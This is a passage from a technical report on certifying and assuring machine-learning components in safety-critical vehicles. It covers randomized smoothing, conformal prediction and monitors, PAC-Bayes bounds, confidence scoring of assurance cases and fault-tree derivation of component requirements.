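Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives the most common answer with probability 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for any other. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could reach this distance by changing a single color value by 163 of its 255 steps, or by changing all 150,528 values of a typical test photograph by less than half a step each.

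The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. In the worst case, all the copies that the network gets wrong lie on the side the cloud moves toward. A shift of distance d then lowers the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). In the example, the probability is 0.75 at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 0.5 at 0.64, where another answer could become equally common. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger distance.

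Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. If the network gave the same answer for 90,000 copies, the lower bound on p₁ would be about 0.897 and the certified distance about 0.63. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The procedure took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

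With σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of ImageNet test images, and it was both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 on 49%. More noise allows larger certified distances but obscures more of the image. A newer approach removes the noise with an image-generating model before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this step introduces a distribution shift because the model estimates the noise inaccurately, and proposes retraining the classifier to compensate.

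The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A vehicle would therefore have to run the network on many noisy copies of each camera frame. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds and returned no answer on 12% of images. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

Another method gives distance certificates without sampling by limiting how quickly the output can change. If a two-class network's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, an image with score s keeps its class within a distance of |s|/K. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful, since ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks entirely from layers with a limit of 1 and scaled them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters.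 These networks are far larger than any in the verification competition, but developers have to design a network this way from the start.

### Conformal prediction

Verification and smoothing both deal with the surroundings of a known image. Conformal prediction instead gives a margin for the next image, whatever it turns out to be. An engineer runs the finished network on n calibration images that it did not train on, and sorts its errors by size. To cover the true value with probability 1 − α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

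P(the true value lies within the margin) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration images and a target of 99%, k is 1,000 × 0.99, or 990. If the 990th smallest error of the centerline network is 1.7 meters, the engineer reports each estimate as plus or minus 1.7 meters. The error on the new image is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest.

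This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, unlike the Gaussian process in the first taxiing study, and it works even for a bad network, though the margin is then wide. But it does require the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Consecutive video frames, for example, are not exchangeable with a frame from next month.

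The 99% is also an average over inputs. Suppose 5% of the images are foggy, and the margin covers the true value in 99.9% of clear images but only 82% of foggy ones. The overall rate is still about 99%. If the aircraft moves to an airport where 20% of the images are foggy, the overall rate falls to about 96%. An engineer can calibrate separately for fog, but that requires enough foggy images and a reliable way to recognize fog.

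The 1% miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With 999 images, there is about a 5% chance that the margin misses the true value more than 1.6% of the time. The method also needs more data to support lower miss rates. The lowest rate that 999 images can support is 0.1%, for which the margin is the largest error in the set. A miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999 images.

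### Conformal alarms in operation

The same ranking can trigger an alarm when inputs stop resembling the training data. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a monitor for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A second network compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. The p-value is the share of calibration images with a reconstruction error at least as large as the new image's, so an unfamiliar image has a small p-value.

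A single small p-value may occur by chance, so the monitor combines several. In a simplified version, it keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each p-value. For familiar images, this factor averages 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and ten in a row would raise it from 1 to almost 10 million. The actual monitor averages over a range of such formulas and raises an alarm when the result is too high.

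Successive camera images are correlated, so one odd but harmless view can produce a run of small p-values. Koutsoukos notes that the total would then keep growing even in familiar conditions. One remedy is to use only a short window of recent images and assume they differ mainly by random noise. This makes the alarm usable, but the p-values lose their guaranteed properties, so the engineer has to set the threshold by experiment.

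In a test with Boeing airport images, airplanes and ground vehicles were the monitor's known classes, and people were the unknown class. The monitor's area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, which is much better than chance but far from a safety guarantee. Given a random image of a person and a random image of a known object, it would rate the person as more unusual about 85% of the time.

Conformal methods can also monitor the network's answers. *Assurance monitoring of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems using inductive conformal prediction* (2021) applies them to a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic sign recognition. The error rates matched the chosen levels. The monitor raised an alarm when it could not determine an answer, but this seldom happened.

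### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network usually does better on its training data than on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds limit this gap without a separate test set. Before training, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over the network's possible weights. Training produces another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n}

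KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the weights from what the developer specified in advance. The bound is informative only if this quantity is small compared with the number of examples.

Suppose the centerline network trains on 60,000 independent images and exceeds its error limit on 1% of them. If KL is 500 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 7.5%. But the network has more than two million weights. If each adds 0.1 to KL, KL is over 200,000 and the bound is above 100%, which is useless. Developers can reduce KL by compressing the network, or by using part of the data to choose P and the rest to compute the bound.

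Even when a PAC-Bayes bound is informative, it is usually looser than the bound from a simple test. If the network exceeded the limit on 1% of 10,000 fresh images, the test would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.2%. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when labeled data are too scarce to set any aside for testing, or when a developer wants to choose among many networks without invalidating the guarantee.

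A PAC-Bayes bound also can't establish very low failure rates with less data than ordinary testing. In the best case, with no training errors and a KL divergence of zero, a sharper version of the formula gives a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 for 60,000 images. That is three times the limit from a failure-free test on the same number of images. The standard guarantee also covers a network that draws new weights from the distribution Q for every prediction, not the fixed network that an aircraft would carry. Like conformal prediction's guarantee, it applies to an average over inputs from the same source as the data.

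### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose a deer is standing on the taxiway, and an obstacle detector that was not trained on images of animals reports a clear path. A verifier could prove that the detector reports a clear path for every image within 2 steps of this one. The proof would be correct, but the aircraft would still hit the deer. Proofs about images without deer wouldn't cover this image either, because a deer changes thousands of color values by far more than 2 steps.

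The specification problem is that engineers can prove only what they can state precisely. Goodloe suggests that robustness to small changes has attracted so much research partly because it is one of the few properties of a perception network that anyone can state precisely enough to check. Some researchers have gone beyond pixel changes, but sometimes only to other very small changes. For example, one competition benchmark covers camera movements, and the movement it gives as an example is a hundredth of a millimeter.

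Specifications can be wrong even for a well-understood function. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory, which was acceptable behavior, so the property needed correcting.

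An engineer wants a guarantee in physical units such as meters and knots, but a verifier works with the scaled numbers that enter the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the embedding gap. *Vehicle* (2024), a tool for bridging it, lets engineers write the requirement in physical terms, along with the rules for converting between physical quantities and network inputs. This suits ACAS Xu, whose inputs are quantities like speed, but for a network that takes camera images, the conversion rule would have to describe how any scene produces an image.

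Defenders of formal methods reply that the whole system may have a precise specification even if the network does not. In a project for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace and its partners gave each component a contract, which states what the component may assume and what it must deliver. For example, the contract for the centerline network might require its estimate to be within 1 meter of the truth in clear daylight. Engineers could then prove that the controller keeps the aircraft within 2 meters of the centerline whenever the network fulfills its contract, and use a monitor to check for clear daylight. In the project's demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, such monitors intervened when the learned component had a simulated defect.

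Closed-loop verification goes further by proving properties of the network and the vehicle together as they move. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate annual competition for such systems. The main verification competition also includes a few related problems. In one set, each problem combines a controller with the equations of motion and requires that a system starting in a safe state remain in one. The requirement applies to every state in the allowed range, not just those near a test example. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

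Another set joins the taxiing aircraft's controller to an image generator, so the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 checks. Their proofs cover whole ranges of positions, which is far more useful than a proof about a few steps of color. However, they apply only to images that the generator can produce. If it was trained on empty taxiways, the proofs don't cover a taxiway with a deer on it.

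Contracts and closed-loop proofs therefore narrow the gap most for controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities. For perception, the proof assumes that the network is accurate, and the evidence for that assumption is again statistical. For such cases, Goodloe suggests specifying safe operation through other parts of the system. For example, a conventional program could stop the aircraft whenever a laser scanner detects anything taller than 30 centimeters in its path. Engineers could verify that program without defining what a deer is, but they would still have to show that the scanner detects deer.

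## Can confidence in a whole safety argument be calculated?

A safety argument for the taxiing aircraft would combine many kinds of evidence, such as test results for the perception network, a proof about the controller and a review of the hazard list. Each piece supports a narrow claim, and narrow claims support broader ones, up to the top claim that the aircraft is safe to use. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to score the evidence and calculate confidence in the top claim from those scores.

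Simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published assurance cases, which contain 110 pieces of evidence on average. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in each of 110 pieces, and the top claim depends on all of them being right. If errors are independent, the confidence that all are right is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%.

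If the assessor knows nothing about how the errors depend on each other, confidence in the whole argument could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. The lower limit applies if the doubts overlap as little as possible, because 110 doubts of 1% each add up to more than 100%. The upper limit applies if the pieces are either all right or all wrong together. To be 95% confident in the whole, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in each piece, whether the errors are independent or their dependence is unknown. It is hard to see how a document review could justify that figure.

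Not every argument needs all its evidence, though. Two pieces may support the same claim, so one can make up for a fault in the other. The proposed methods differ mainly in how they combine claims and how they treat missing or conflicting evidence.

### How a number passes up the argument

A Bayesian network, which the taxiing study used to estimate the aircraft's position, can also represent an argument. Each claim is a variable that is either true or false, and a table gives its probability for every combination of true and false supporting claims. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recalculated part of an example by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the claim is that a safety manual gives developers the information they need. The assessor is 80% confident that the manual states the constraints on development,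 80% confident that it states the product's scope, and certain that it defines a safe state.

According to the table, the claim is certain if the manual states both the constraints and the scope. Its probability is 0.6 if the manual states only the constraints, 0.4 if it states only the scope, and 0.24 if it states neither. The confidence in the claim is therefore

0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.24 = 0.81

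This result feeds into the table for the next claim up. A full table doubles in size with each additional supporting claim, so Hobbs and Lloyd generate it from a few settings. The assessor chooses whether the step works like "and" or "or", gives each supporting claim a weight, and adds a term for doubt that those claims don't explain.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among "true", "false" and "don't know". In an example by Ayoub and colleagues, a fault analysis gets weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and a set of tests gets 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from the two sources, discards the combinations in which one source supports "true" and the other "false", and rescales the rest. The combined weight for "true" is

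(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.815

This is higher than the weight from either source alone, as expected when two sources mostly agree. But the rule discards their disagreement, which may be the most important finding in safety engineering.

Subjective logic expresses each judgment as an opinion, which consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. These sum to 1. An assessor can state an opinion directly or calculate it from r successes and s failures. The calculation adds a constant W, usually 2, to the number of observations, which gives a total of N = r + s + W. The opinion is then

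b = r/N, d = s/N, u = W/N

CUBICS uses the same formula for uncertainty. A separate formula combines opinions about claims that must all hold, and another combines opinions about alternatives. A third, cumulative fusion, merges independent sources of evidence about a single claim by adding their counts.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. After adding some uncertainty about the dataset, they use these values as their opinion of the claim about the network's performance.

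This treats the detector's success rate as if it were confidence in a claim, but the two can differ greatly. Given the counts, the detector almost certainly finds at least 90% of cones, but the probability that it finds at least 97% is below 0.1%. The formula gives a belief of 0.956 for both claims because it doesn't include the required rate.

Diemert and Weber's Certus method expresses confidence in words instead of numbers. The assessor gives each piece of evidence one of nine levels, from "reject" to "certain", and writes a rule for each step in the argument, for example that a claim gets the lowest level among its supporting claims. Under this rule, strong evidence can't mask a weak piece, but the number of pieces makes no difference. If there were 110 pieces, each with 99% confidence, the rule would give the top claim 99%, the most optimistic value in the range above.

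### NASA's altered examples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center examined 12 proposals from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or closely related methods such as subjective logic, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer.

The two researchers reproduced these examples where they could. They then changed the facts of each example but kept the original weights and rules, so that unusual settings could not explain a strange result. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 proposals. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example too unclear to alter. The table shows four of the changes, each to a different proposal's example.

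| Change to the example | Confidence in the top claim before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| One of 21 hazards loses its evidence because engineers gave a proof tool the wrong premises | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| An airspeed sensor fails more often than the argument allows | Most likely "high" | Most likely "medium" |
| A test of safety software fails, while a stronger proof supports the same software | 0.94 | 0.90 |
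| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

In the first two rows, the method averages the supporting claims, so strong evidence about one hazard or component hides a serious problem with another. The airspeed example comes from a 2011 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, written before Denney and Pai worked on the taxiing aircraft. In the third row, the evidence for and against the software is evenly balanced, but the method requires only that either the software or a separate timer work. When Graydon and Holloway added a weak code inspection that found no problem, the evidence came out in the software's favor. An engineer would want to know why the test failed before counting the evidence on each side.

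A method by Cyra and Górski had the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway tested it on 20 hazards, entering certainty that engineers had dealt with four of them, "very high" confidence for 13 and "high" confidence for three. The result was "very low" confidence in safety, because the method in effect multiplies the beliefs. It gave the same result when there was almost no evidence that engineers had dealt with one hazard and certainty about the other 19, though engineers would respond to the two cases very differently.

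Some problems had little to do with the formulas. One method uses a questionnaire to score how trustworthy a list of hazards is, and one of its questions is whether information exists on the competence of the people involved. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence. That record is information on their competence, so the answer is yes, and their list could get a very high score.

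The researchers also tested how the number of hazards affects the score. In the example with 21 hazards, they merged 19 into one without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable. But they divided by 21 although only three hazards remained. The correct average is 0.555, so the score does depend on how engineers group the hazards, but less than reported. There is also a problem with the corrected result. The method's informal test for acceptance compares belief with uncertainty, which is only about 0.075 here, so the argument would pass with one of its three hazards unsupported.

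Graydon and Holloway acknowledged that a method could fail on some examples and still be accurate on average, and they did not conclude that the underlying theories are wrong. But they argued that a method's proponents must show this average accuracy by experiment or historical study. They saw no plausible justification for using any of the methods to decide whether a critical system should enter service until that had been done.

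### A different rule for each kind of step

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a method that they say avoids these problems. They had previously recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts at every step, but they now accept that both make confidence in the top claim of any large argument very low. Their new method chooses a rule for each step based on how the supporting claims relate to each other. All the rules are simple, and some are just the upper or lower limits that apply when the dependence between claims is unknown.

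The table applies the rules to three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the supporting claims relate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about dependence | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, and each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, given that the earlier claims hold (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
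| Each covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts matter equally | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each covers a separate part, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| All address the same concerns and overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| All address the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The results run from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can matter far more than the original scores. Raising all three scores by 5 points would raise the average by only 5 points. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules when the relationship is unclear and investigating further if the results differ much.

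The method combines confidence in the supporting claims, then multiplies the result by confidence in a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the step is valid. For an argument about hazards, the sideclaim might be that the list of hazards is complete. This solves the problem in the last row of NASA's table. With 90% confidence in the combined claims, the result is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, but only 0.09% if confidence in the list is 0.1%.

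The problem of merged hazards mostly disappears too, if the weights reflect risk. Suppose one claim has 95% confidence, another has 50%, and each covers half the risk. The weighted average is 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first claim into ten, each with 95% confidence and a twentieth of the risk, the average is still 72.5%. With equal weights for all 11 claims, the average would rise to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby give a different defense. They argue that each smaller claim would have weaker evidence and so a lower score. That may be true of a test campaign split into ten parts, but not necessarily of ten separate proofs.

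The formulas can still give high overall confidence when one hazard among many is unsupported. If 20 hazards have a confidence of 95% and one has 5%, the average is about 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their rules are not very sensitive to a single weak claim. Their process prevents the 5% case by requiring people to judge every claim true before anyone calculates a probability, and nobody would accept a claim with 5% confidence. This is reasonable, but any of the methods that NASA criticized could add the same safeguard. The safeguard works less well for a claim with 60% confidence, which a tired reviewer might accept and an average would then hide.

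A deeper problem is that averaging seems to greatly overstate confidence in the claim that engineers have dealt properly with every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true. Suppose there are 21 equally important hazards, each with an independent 95% chance that engineers have dealt with it properly. The average is 95%, which is the probability that they have dealt properly with a hazard picked at random. The probability that they have dealt properly with all 21 is 0.95²¹, or 34%.

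Sideclaims can also have the strange effect of making favourable evidence lower the calculated confidence. In one of the authors' examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. The assessor is 90% confident in the sideclaim that they are independent enough, so the final figure is 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although the analysis found nothing wrong.

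Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that a second method adds little when its independence is doubtful, but in their calculation the second method reduces confidence. The calculation wrongly treats the claim as certainly false if the sideclaim is false. Even if the two methods overlap completely, the assessor still has 95% confidence from testing. Including this gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

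### Judging the argument before scoring it

Bloomfield and Rushby see the calculation as the last and least important part of an assessment. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, requires an argument to be sound before anyone scores it. Assessors first check that each claim follows from the claims below it and that the evidence supports the claims based on it. They then look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers must answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. For example, engineers might accept ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool, but a hundred might be too many.

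Probabilities then have two main uses. One is deciding how much effort to spend. A component whose failure would be a nuisance needs less evidence than one whose failure would be catastrophic, and scores can help engineers reduce the evidence consistently. The argument must be sound in both cases, but the required confidence can differ.

The other use is to find weak points in the argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with a Bayesian network for software testing. Engineers derive both the software and the test oracle (which decides whether each test output is correct) from the same specification, so an error there can affect both. According to the published results, faulty software would pass its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% if the engineers had first confirmed that the specification was easy to test against. This suggests that the oracle is a weak part of the argument.

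The example's probability tables give about 14% and 8%, which differ from the published results. The tables match those results only if faulty software passes a faulty oracle 86% of the time, rather than the printed 30%, so someone may have entered a value incorrectly. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, so the conclusion about the oracle still holds. The absolute values mean little anyway, because the authors describe their inputs as "plucked from the air".

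They also describe a formula that combines confidence in an argument with the risk if it is wrong. If P is the probability that the argument is right, the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if it is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose, in an invented example, that an argument concludes that a component fails once in a billion hours, and the assessor is 99% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the component fails once in 100,000 hours. The overall rate is then about one failure in 10 million hours, 100 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To keep the overall rate within twice the claimed rate, the assessor's doubt could be at most about 0.01%. Claiming a very low failure rate therefore requires very high confidence in the argument as well as in the component.

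### Arguments about learned components

Evidence about learned components often consists of counts, which suits subjective logic. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend subjective logic to cover nearly every part of an argument diagram. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion. Each arrow gets two opinions, one on how likely the conclusion is if its support holds and one on how likely it is if the support fails. Assessors must therefore justify every step of reasoning as well as every piece of evidence.

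The researchers demonstrate the method on a small argument about two hazards. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. The missing 0.14 comes from the reasoning steps, because the researchers assumed a belief of 0.95 in each one. With more realistic evidence, belief in the top claim is 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21.

One of the claims in this argument has no evidence, yet it barely affects the score. It is one of two lines of support for another claim, and the researchers combine the two by fusion, which ignores a source that contributes nothing. That makes sense if the line without evidence is an optional extra. But if the engineers included it because they thought the other line was not enough, the argument is unfinished and the score does not show it.

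The independence assumption is probably a bigger problem. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or model. A developer might report a detector's recall, robustness and accuracy at night, all measured on images from one city. If the images don't represent the roads where the car will drive, all three results are misleading. Fusion would still treat them as independent evidence and reduce the uncertainty with each one.

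Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assess the component later, when it is already in use. Their software checks the cone detector in each frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the software updates the opinion about the detector's performance. Frames without violations slowly raise belief and reduce uncertainty. A violation also immediately moves some of the existing belief to disbelief, which lowers confidence more than just counting it as another failure would.

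The researchers chose this rule because a violation may require a quick response, and they state that it departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. A violation after a long clean record removes more belief than the same violation at the start, because there is more belief to remove. The score therefore works as an alarm, but it is not the probability that the claim is true.

The tests took place in a simulator, which provided the true position of every cone. A real car would need another way to identify what its detector had missed. The method also assumes that successive ten-frame windows are independent, though consecutive video frames rarely are.

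### The work involved

Diemert and Weber estimated how long it takes to score a typical assurance case. They modeled an argument with 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence, close to the average of the published cases, and counted the decisions each method requires. They assumed that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes and that each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds. They also assumed that software supplies sensible default settings for four steps out of five.

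| Method | Hours with default settings | Hours if the assessor makes every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 26 | 34 |

The Dempster-Shafer method takes about twice as long because the assessor must make two judgments about each piece of evidence. The worst case for Certus is extreme because the assessor would have to write out a result for every combination of its nine levels. The language's shortcuts are designed to avoid this.

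Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. Most of the total comes from assuming that each of the 132 pieces of evidence takes five minutes to assess, which adds up to 11 hours. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone approved a document, but judging whether a simulator is realistic enough to test a perception network could take days. If the average were an hour, Certus would take about 134 hours. The small difference between Certus and the Bayesian network is too sensitive to these assumptions to favor either one. The figures exclude the time needed to write the argument and collect the evidence.

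For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. Participants most often gained confidence through review by colleagues, a search for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods. Their reasons for avoiding quantitative methods included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results, and doubts about whether the methods were trustworthy. The sample may not represent the field because the researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, but it included people from a range of industries.

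Engineers who already search for defeaters could use a simpler score that Goodenough and colleagues proposed. The score is the number of doubts the engineers have answered out of the number they have raised, such as 18 out of 20, and it is not converted into a probability. It is easy to understand, but engineers can inflate it by raising doubts that are easy to answer.

### Have the scores predicted failures?

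The most direct test of a confidence score would be to compare it with what happened later. Graydon and Holloway found no such comparison for any of the 12 proposals. The later papers on the Assurance 2.0 method, Certus and subjective logic don't include one either. They use worked examples, estimates and simulations instead.

Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments. In one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge simple arguments and compared their answers with the calculated ones. The typical difference was about one category on a verbal scale, roughly as large as the difference when the same student judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the formulas, which made close agreement likely. Agreement also doesn't show that the students or the formulas were right.

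The other was a survey by Nair and colleagues, who presented their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral. The experts had no data on its accuracy, so the survey measured only how convincing they found the presentation.

Comparing scores with accidents would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. By the 3/p rule, showing that fewer than 1% of a set of claims are false would require checking about 300 claims and finding them all true. Engineers also change systems after they enter service, so an old score may no longer apply to the system that fails. Graydon and Holloway suggested two easier first tests: different assessors should give similar scores to the same argument, and different acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar scores. Failing either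 test would be a serious problem, but passing both would not prove that a method is accurate, since a method that always gave "medium" would pass.

Claims lower in the argument would be easier to check against what actually happens. An assessor could record 80% confidence that the cone detector will find at least 90% of cones next month, and learn within weeks whether it did. A few hundred such predictions would show whether the assessor's 80% can be trusted, but not whether a method correctly combines such figures into confidence that the whole car is safe.

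## How do system safety targets and standards translate into a requirement on one component?

A developer can test whether a detector finds at least 90% of traffic cones, but whether 90% is enough depends on what the rest of the vehicle does when the detector misses one. Engineers therefore start from the accidents that the whole system must avoid and derive the requirements for each component from those.

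### From a hazard to a failure rate

Dong and colleagues did this for their simulated underwater vehicle, which inspects pipelines and similar assets and then docks by itself. They first set out what the vehicle must do on a mission, such as recognize every asset on its list, avoid collisions and keep a minimum distance from each asset.

They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to consider how each part of a system, or each flow of data between parts, could deviate from its intended behavior. One flow runs from the object detector to the software that plans the vehicle's path. If the detector misclassifies an object, the path planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle may come too close to an asset or hit it. The proposed remedies include acoustic guidance, a greater distance whenever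 the detector is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for recognizing critical objects. That minimum is a requirement on the learned component, but a HAZOP doesn't provide a number for it.

The number comes from a fault tree. The event to avoid, such as losing the safe distance to an asset, is at the top, and basic events, such as a misclassification or a propeller failure, are at the bottom. Logic gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, so small probabilities roughly add up. An AND gate requires all of them to happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. One HAZOP entry can have several causes and consequences, so Dong and colleagues first wrote out chains of events that link each cause to a consequence. Each chain became a path in the tree.

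Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle may lose its safe distance on at most 10 missions in 100,000. Thruster failures account for 2 of these and navigation errors for 3, which leaves 5 for misclassified assets. If the acoustic guidance fails to correct 1 misclassification in 100, the detector may misclassify an asset on at most 500 missions in 100,000, or 1 in 200.

This figure is per mission, but a neural network's errors are counted per image. If the vehicle passes six assets per mission, the limit is about 1 in 1,200 encounters. If each encounter produces 200 images, a single wrong image is enough to cause a failure, and errors are independent, the limit is about 1 in 240,000 images. But if the detector gets either all the images in an encounter right or all of them wrong, an error rate of 1 in 1,200 images is low enough. The same system target can therefore produce component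 targets that differ by a factor of 200, depending on how errors cluster.

Engineers can also change the design instead of the detector. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different combinations of basic-event probabilities until the top-level risk is tolerable, then retraining the network if it falls short. They count only misclassifications that affect safety.

The target at the top of the tree has to come from outside it. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on the cost of reducing them further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For their vehicle, Dong and colleagues suggest matching the performance of human divers and the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but they set no target because data on that performance may be lacking.

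### When a backup fails for the same reason

The AND gate is the most valuable part of a fault tree for a learned component, because a backup can make up for a mediocre network. Mistakes there are also the most serious. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle once in 1,000 demands, and a separate monitor fails once in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10 million demands. But if the monitor also fails on a tenth of the detector's misses, both fail once in 10,000 demands, which is 1,000 times as often.

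In the second case, every failure of the monitor coincides with a missed obstacle, because the monitor fails only once in 10,000 demands overall. Testing the two components separately would give the same failure rates in both cases, so only a test of the pair can reveal the difference.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause may be a difficult scene, such as fog in the earlier example of two centerline networks, but it may also be a shared power supply or a gap in the training data that both networks used. In murky water, a second camera's images would be no clearer than the first's. A sonar might work better, although particles in the water can degrade its images too.

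To measure the overlap, an engineer has to test the monitor on obstacles that the detector missed. By the 3/p rule, the monitor must catch about 300 of these obstacles in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 demands, collecting 300 misses would take about 300,000 demands.

Overlap also tightens the requirement on the detector. In the underwater example, if the acoustic guidance fails to correct 1 misclassification in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the detector's limit drops from 1 in 200 missions to 1 in 2,000.

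### Accurate components in unsafe systems

A component's accuracy can be a poor guide to safety because the rest of the system matters so much. Suppose one vehicle's detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and has no backup. Another vehicle's detector misses 1 in 100, but an independent monitor stops the vehicle in all but 1 in 10,000 of those cases. The second vehicle fails to respond to only 1 obstacle in a million, which is 100 times less often than the first, even though its detector misses 100 times as many obstacles. However, its monitor has to make an emergency stop at about 1 obstacle in 100.

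The kind of error also matters. Dong and colleagues point out that in the Siemens challenge, labeling a red signal as green is a safety problem, while labeling a green one as red only hurts performance. A classifier that mislabels 1 signal in 1,000, always red as green, is more dangerous than one that mislabels 1 in 50, always green as red. Accuracy also doesn't measure timing, and a correct label may arrive too late for the vehicle to turn.

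### Combining the confidence of several monitors

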